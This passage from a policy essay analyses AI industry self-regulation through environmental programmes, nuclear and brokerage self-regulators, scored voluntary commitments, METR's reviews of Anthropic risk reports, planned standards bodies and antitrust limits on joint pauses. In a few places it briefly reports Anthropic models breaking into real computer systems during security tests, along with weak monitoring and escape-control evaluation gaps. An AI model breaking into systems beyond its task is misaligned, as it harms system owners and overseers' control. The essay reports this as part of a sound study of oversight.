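Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that joined. Participating firms' plants emitted 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically comparable plants of other firms. For comparison, pollution across the sample fell by about 4 percent a year between 1988 and 2001. Perhaps the label relieved members of some of the public pressure that pushed other firms to improve, though the figures cannot show this directly.

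Both studies compare members with non-members, so neither can detect a benefit the two groups shared, such as better methods spreading from Responsible Care to firms outside it. The plants also reported their own emissions, and members may have reported more completely than non-members. Still, these are poor results for a programme the industry created to restore public trust.

### Clubs with weak swords

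ISO 14001, a standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, dates from 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it governs procedures and sets no limit on the harm itself. But a facility that wants the certificate must pass audits by an outside body.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. To try to account for selection, Potoski and Prakash jointly modelled which facilities sought a certificate and how their emissions then changed. They also controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and its record with regulators. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of more than 3,700 facilities published the same year, they found that certification also improved compliance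 with government regulations.

Their explanation draws on the economics of clubs. A club good is a benefit that members share and outsiders can't enjoy, like a private swimming pool. A certificate's good reputation is a club good, because only certified firms can use it with customers, regulators and neighbours. Clean air isn't, because a polluter's neighbours breathe it whoever paid for it. A voluntary programme can therefore give firms a private reason to produce a public benefit. In the ten-firm example, a firm that skipped the safety standard still received all the benefit of the others' caution, but it would miss out on a club's reputation.

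But members can free ride on the reputation too. Suppose ten firms form a club whose good name brings each of them 8 if they all comply, and complying costs each of them 6. Each member is then 2 better off than an outsider. If one member secretly stops complying, and this eventually lowers the value of the shared name to each member by 0.8, the cheat saves 6 and comes out 5.2 ahead. If audits catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 10.4 to deter cheating.

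Potoski and Prakash call a programme's means of enforcement its "swords": outside audits, publication of the results, and punishment by the sponsor. ISO 14001 has a weak sword, because it requires audits but doesn't make the findings public. Responsible Care had none of the three in the years that King and Lenox studied.

This difference may explain why one programme seems to have worked and the other didn't, but the two studies can't establish that. Responsible Care covered whole companies in one industry, under pressure from their trade association, while ISO 14001 attracted individual facilities in many industries. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four more similar programmes, all run by trade associations. Those without real penalties tended to attract the more polluting firms, whereas a forestry programme that would expel members attracted cleaner ones. Four programmes are a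 small sample, but the result matches the three-firm example's prediction.

Audits also differ in quality. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the plants were chosen at random, selection can't explain the result. The law required these audits, but auditors have the same incentive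 to report falsely when a company chooses and pays them for a voluntary certificate.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments had no auditor, no penalty and no procedure for reporting progress. (A White House accord of September 2026 does involve outside auditors.) Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the companies had done to meet the 2023 commitments.

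They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met an indicator. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and agreed in 363 of 480 cases. The whole group settled the rest.

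The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

Wang and colleagues' scores measure disclosure, so a zero on an indicator doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. They used no leaks, press reports or outside tests, and the companies had never agreed to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that quietly kept every promise would have scored badly, and one that described a safeguard it didn't use could have scored well. The study also has no earlier baseline, so it can't show whether companies changed anything because they had signed.

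Scores varied more between commitments than between most companies. Labelling the origin of images and audio had the highest average, 92 percent, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no models for generating images or audio automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them still averaged about 84 percent, and six of those eight sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the standard for content credentials.

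Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and none scored above two out of three. Some of those eleven largely don't develop models, so they have little to protect. The commitment to reward outsiders for finding flaws also scored poorly, at 34 percent.

A journalist at MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues recount that the companies' answers also contained more evidence of technical steps, such as testing and watermarking, than of sharing information or helping outsiders report problems. Both methods rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

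### Grading what companies wrote

A narrower question is how much a company promises in its frontier safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed serious risks for decades.

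Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, so it is more useful to compare them with the best commitments AI companies have already made. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
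|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risk | 39% | 17% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits that decision. Companies don't need new science to set this up, since banks and airlines have done it for years. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Analysing the risks of AI is harder, and even the best practices combined scored only 39 percent on it. Immature science may well explain some of the low scores, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of internal audit.

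Vague wording often makes the frameworks hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All the companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining it can truthfully say it has kept its promise whatever it does. Some companies also weakened commitments in later versions without explaining why.

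These grades are based on companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what it commits to in writing, and that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. A company with good practices but few written commitments would get a low grade.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe a version with 33 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company earned more than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than today's. The panel relies mostly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the index too largely measures disclosure. It measures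 conduct more directly where it uses test results for the companies' models, because those results don't depend on what the developer has written.

### Letting METR in

Someone has to look inside a company to see whether it follows a standard it has adopted. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, has done more of this publicly than most. Anthropic has replaced its earlier promise to pause with regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed several parts of them.

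An outside reviewer can sometimes improve the document itself. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR then updated its review to cover them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the internal version of the August report, but had no wider access to the company. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that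 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone grading only the published report would have missed.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

Both the access and the cuts were much deeper in November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

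This bore directly on one of Anthropic's commitments, because its policy contains a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, though based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

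Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusion about the speed-up because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. That reason is plausible, since other developers could use a description of what speeds up research, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything.

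Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the omissions noted in the report, the companies withheld almost nothing important to its conclusions.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR's findings with research that OpenAI published later in November. OpenAI released richer data and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in its own rate of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply differ, but outsiders have little chance of finding out because so much of the evidence about Anthropic is missing.

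METR's independence is also incomplete. It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the auditors in Gujarat. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the companies have given it free use of their models, and it can do this work only while they give it access. Mother Jones also reports that one of the November report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to withdraw.

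Giving a reviewer access to records can be useful even before the reviewer reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 records of security tests had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

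All this access may still not amount to an audit, because an auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An ISO 14001 auditor can at least compare a factory with a written standard, but an evaluator judging whether risk is "low" must decide what counts as low, and readers who can't see the evidence have to trust that judgement.

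### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

A cynic would expect companies to keep only the promises that also help their business. Some of Wang and colleagues' indicators fit this prediction well.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report what the models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
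| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help the public understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which is a form of advertising. Warning customers about improper uses helps a company shift the blame when something goes wrong. Giving a safety team the power to delay a product does not attract customers.

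Other results don't fit. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average of all, even though weights are among a developer's most valuable property and it has a strong commercial reason to guard them. Rewards for reporting flaws are a cheap way to find security holes before criminals do. Helping the public understand AI would be good publicity, but no company earned the point. Companies probably do protect their weights but say little about it, because describing the defences could help a thief. The table is therefore better evidence that companies publicise what helps them sell than that they do only what helps them sell.

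Some low scores may reflect a strict reading of vague wording rather than a company's lack of effort, since it is unclear exactly what a company must do to "advance privacy" or "protect children". But vagueness can also raise scores. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Vague wording therefore makes the scores less reliable without clearly pushing them up or down.

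The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45 percent. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple's score, since it had only about five months.

Six of the seven early signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Forum members averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37 percent, below the average for the companies that signed later. Its score suggests that early signing does not explain the higher scores, but this is weak evidence because Inflection is only one company and lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

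Membership may not have made the difference either, because the companies that joined could have been more careful to begin with, as with ISO 14001. The commitments also made most sense for these companies, since the White House had the most powerful models in mind. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signatories' business better.

Company size alone explains less. The smaller developers Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all scored below 45 percent, perhaps because they had fewer people to write reports. But Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, and the much smaller Anthropic came second. With only 16 companies, no statistical method could separate the effects of size, membership, signing date and type of business with much confidence.

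Evidence about safety measures that cost firms money tests the cynic's view better than evidence about disclosure. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported in 2025 that they had strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Buyers pay little for this kind of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei writes that Anthropic's biological filters block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors win customers by being more permissive. Amodei lists the filters among several steps that cost the company money. He chose the examples himself, and Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that circumstances forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

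Anthropic kept these filters even though they lose it some customers in one field, but it dropped its promise to pause. A pause could have lost it its place at the frontier. Perhaps companies will accept a moderate loss for the safety of strangers, but not one that threatens their position. This view is milder than the cynic's, but two promises by one company are little evidence for it.

Even a promise a company means to keep can fail in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. Throughout those 11 months, Anthropic could have received full marks on a rubric that scored documents, because the filters existed and the company had said so.

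## Industry bodies that set shared rules, and the limits set by competition law

A company that writes its own safety rules also decides what counts as breaking them. A self-regulatory body, through which an industry sets and polices rules for its own members, takes some of those decisions away from the company. It can set a common test, inspect members regularly and impose penalties.

A shared test reduces false alarms. Suppose two developers have each promised to stay careful as long as the other does, and each releases four models a year. If each mistakes one in ten of the other's careful releases for a careless one, the chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. A shared test that cut the error rate to one in a hundred would raise that chance to 92 percent.

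Inspections shorten how long a firm can profit from cheating. As in the repeated game described earlier, cooperation is easier to sustain when rivals notice cheating sooner.

Penalties are harder to arrange because a member can resign rather than pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. In the ten-firm example, each firm gets 4 if all ten adopt the safety standard, and a firm that alone refuses gets 9. If a body catches every member that cheats and fines it 8, a cheating member is left with only 1. But a member that resigns first keeps the 9. The fine therefore works only if leaving costs the firm more than 5, perhaps because insurers charge outsiders 6 more.

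Two American bodies, one for nuclear plants and one for stockbrokers, have made leaving expensive in different ways.

### Nuclear operators that pay for each other's accidents

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

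INPO has traditionally sent a team to each plant about every two years, for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies' plants. They watch control-room shifts, follow maintenance jobs and interview workers, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives learn at an annual meeting which companies did well and which did badly. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the executives' embarrassment in front of their peers as one of INPO's main sources of influence.

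Operators also have money at stake. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance. An operator's contribution can exceed $100 million per reactor, so each operator has a direct interest in how well the others run their plants.

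A regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also backs INPO and can shut a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money every day. INPO then told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the two top executives left early the next year.

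Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year two decades later. The drop wasn't all INPO's doing, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Inspectors from both organizations also visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without noticing that acid was eating a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which workers found in 2002.

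Unlike AI developers, most of INPO's members were regional monopolies in its first decades, so a utility in Ohio could show its mistakes to an engineer from Georgia without losing customers.

### Brokers that can't resign

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerages that compete fiercely with one another. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes it as an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm cannot quit FINRA and stay in the business.

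FINRA's examiners review firms' records and sales practices. Its enforcement staff can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar a broker from the industry. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included system outages and misleading information, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.

The SEC limits this power by approving FINRA's rules and hearing appeals against its penalties. Firms can then appeal to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. When firms are required to join a private regulator, a public agency needs to oversee it, partly to protect those firms.

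Compulsory membership doesn't guarantee good inspections. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and neither these bodies nor the SEC uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

FINRA's examiners at least have detailed rules to apply and thousands of similar firms to compare. AI evaluators have few companies to compare and, as Cotra pointed out, no settled methods for measuring some of the most serious risks.

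### What the AI bodies can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest industry body for frontier AI, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In their announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised better technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to joint projects. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum gives companies a place to compare tests, but it has no published system of inspections or fines, so it does little to restrain a member that skips them.

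Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning something stronger. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same month that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models they considered too dangerous. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

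Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not get enough support inside the administration. The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards.

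The Authority was due to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and apparently had not launched by early December. Some news aggregators describe it as already operating, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed this. The planned body would resemble FINRA, but without SEC oversight or compulsory membership.

The White House accord is further along. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that each company promised to set up:

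- controls that monitor a model during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

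On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

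The auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors to apply six different tests. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and her colleagues changed the system. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which could eventually make the audits comparable.

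The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, has a wider membership and looser promises. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

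| Body or agreement | Members | Main duties | Who checks | Cost of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | US nuclear operators | Meet operating standards and accept inspections | INPO staff and peers from other plants | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, and a regulator that can close the plant |
| FINRA | Nearly all US brokerages that deal with the public | Follow its rulebook | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
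| Frontier Model Forum | Four founders, later Amazon and Meta | Contribute to joint safety work | No public inspections | No published penalties |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing before release and incident reports | Outside auditors that it certifies | Not yet known |
| White House accord | Six companies | Four layers of controls | An auditor and a board committee at each company | Bad publicity |
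| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing and shared alerts | No common inspector reported | No penalties reported |

OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in all four AI initiatives and deserve credit for taking part. But none of the four yet imposes a heavy penalty for leaving. AI developers don't have to help pay when a competitor causes an accident, and they have no mutual insurer that requires membership. No US regulator has a clear general power to shut down a frontier developer that fails an industry inspection.

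Damage to reputation is the main penalty that remains. It may be stronger than the table suggests, since a company that left an accord with the president would face difficult questions from customers and investors. There are also few frontier developers, so each one is conspicuous. This should do more to deter a company from failing to hire an auditor, which everyone would notice, than from hiring a lenient one.

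### Sharing tests, setting minimums, delaying releases

An industry body that can punish firms to promote safety can also use that power to protect its members from competition. American and European law both restrict what competitors may agree on.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its damages.

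Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or advance technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and do not eliminate it.

Sharing test methods carries the least antitrust risk. If one developer shows another how to check whether a model can write malicious code, both can still compete on everything they sell. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques. The risk grows if engineers also discuss prices, customers or when the next model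 will be ready, and European law makes a similar distinction between technical and commercial information.

Agreeing on minimum safeguards is riskier, because the minimum removes some products from the market. Competitors can abuse this to keep out rival products, as a US case shows. In 1980 an association that writes a widely used electrical safety code was about to approve plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and it failed by four votes. A manufacturer of plastic pipes sued, and in *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel makers' campaign as protected political lobbying. The court accepted that private safety standards can help competition, provided that safeguards prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the process.

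Under EU guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. A body that penalizes non-compliance can't meet the last condition. It may still be legal, but its members would have to justify the restriction on competition.

EU competition law might allow firms to agree on shared AI safety rules even if those rules restrict competition. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient washing machines, even though this removed some cheap models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. Current EU guidelines are stricter, and count benefits to the wider public only if the product's own consumers share in them enough to make up for what they lose.

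A safety standard is most useful when it helps people whom firms have little commercial reason to protect, but the main test in competition law is whether the market's own customers gain. Some standards do both. A filter that prevents a biological attack, for example, protects the chatbot's users along with everybody else.

Agreeing to delay releases carries the most legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products. A US court could treat it as a limit on output and rule it illegal per se.

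Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people outside any transaction, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

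The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models pause. If every company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A signed pact among them carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for defecting, also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

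European law is no more lenient on joint delays. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The three carmakers had used technical meetings to agree on tank sizes for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had assured one another that they wouldn't clean the exhaust better than the law required. Their agreement held back a protective technology, unlike a pact between AI companies to delay a dangerous one. But the fine did not depend on any agreement about prices, so a joint limit on technical progress can be enough to break competition law.

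### Does safety work need an exemption?

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's confidence, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

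Lehane is probably right about discussions between competitors. Altman's examples, independent auditors and written safety cases before major training runs, are steps a company can take alone. But neither remark settles whether competitors may agree to slow down. The joint limits on AI capability that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would be much harder to defend under competition law than a discussion of test methods.

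Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California over the September exchange, six days after Amodei's essay, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the leaders of the four companies made an illegal agreement when they publicly backed a slowdown on the same day, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

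The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Rivals may independently announce similar plans, and a chief executive who praises a competitor's essay hasn't necessarily promised anything. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported in November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but the ruling was procedural. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend against. An earlier article in Lawfare argued that the mere perception of a threat from antitrust enforcers can deter cautious companies.

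US enforcers have mostly opposed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

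Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has also asked the agencies for clearer guidance on safety testing and standards.

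A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter" stating whether the department intends to challenge it. This process seems well suited to a shared testing programme. But the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although courts may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq. An agreement with the president offers no firm protection either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew of or approved their scheme, since Congress had not authorised the scheme.

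The companies may have wanted more than Amodei's narrow waiver. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

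Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in the EU have nobody to ask for a waiver. Since 2004, they have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception in Article 101. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this is not an exemption and doesn't bind national courts.

### Whose costs a shared rule raises

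Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but CNA reports that he objects over who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Ferguson similarly suspects the companies of wanting barriers to entry that would protect their position.

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new rule requires every developer to pay 20 million dollars a year for evaluations. This is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of 10 billion, but 10 percent for one with sales of 200 million. If the smaller company closes and the larger one picks up half of its sales at a 30 percent profit, the larger company gains 30 million and pays 20 million, so it would support the rule even if the evaluations never prevented an accident.

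The "cartel" and barrier-to-entry charges concern different harms, and a rule may cause only one of them. A cartel that restricts its members' output hurts customers but usually helps competitors outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly slowed down, Cohere would have more time to catch up. An expensive certificate that customers came to expect would be a greater concern for Cohere. The class action over the slowdown and Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules are therefore largely about different harms.

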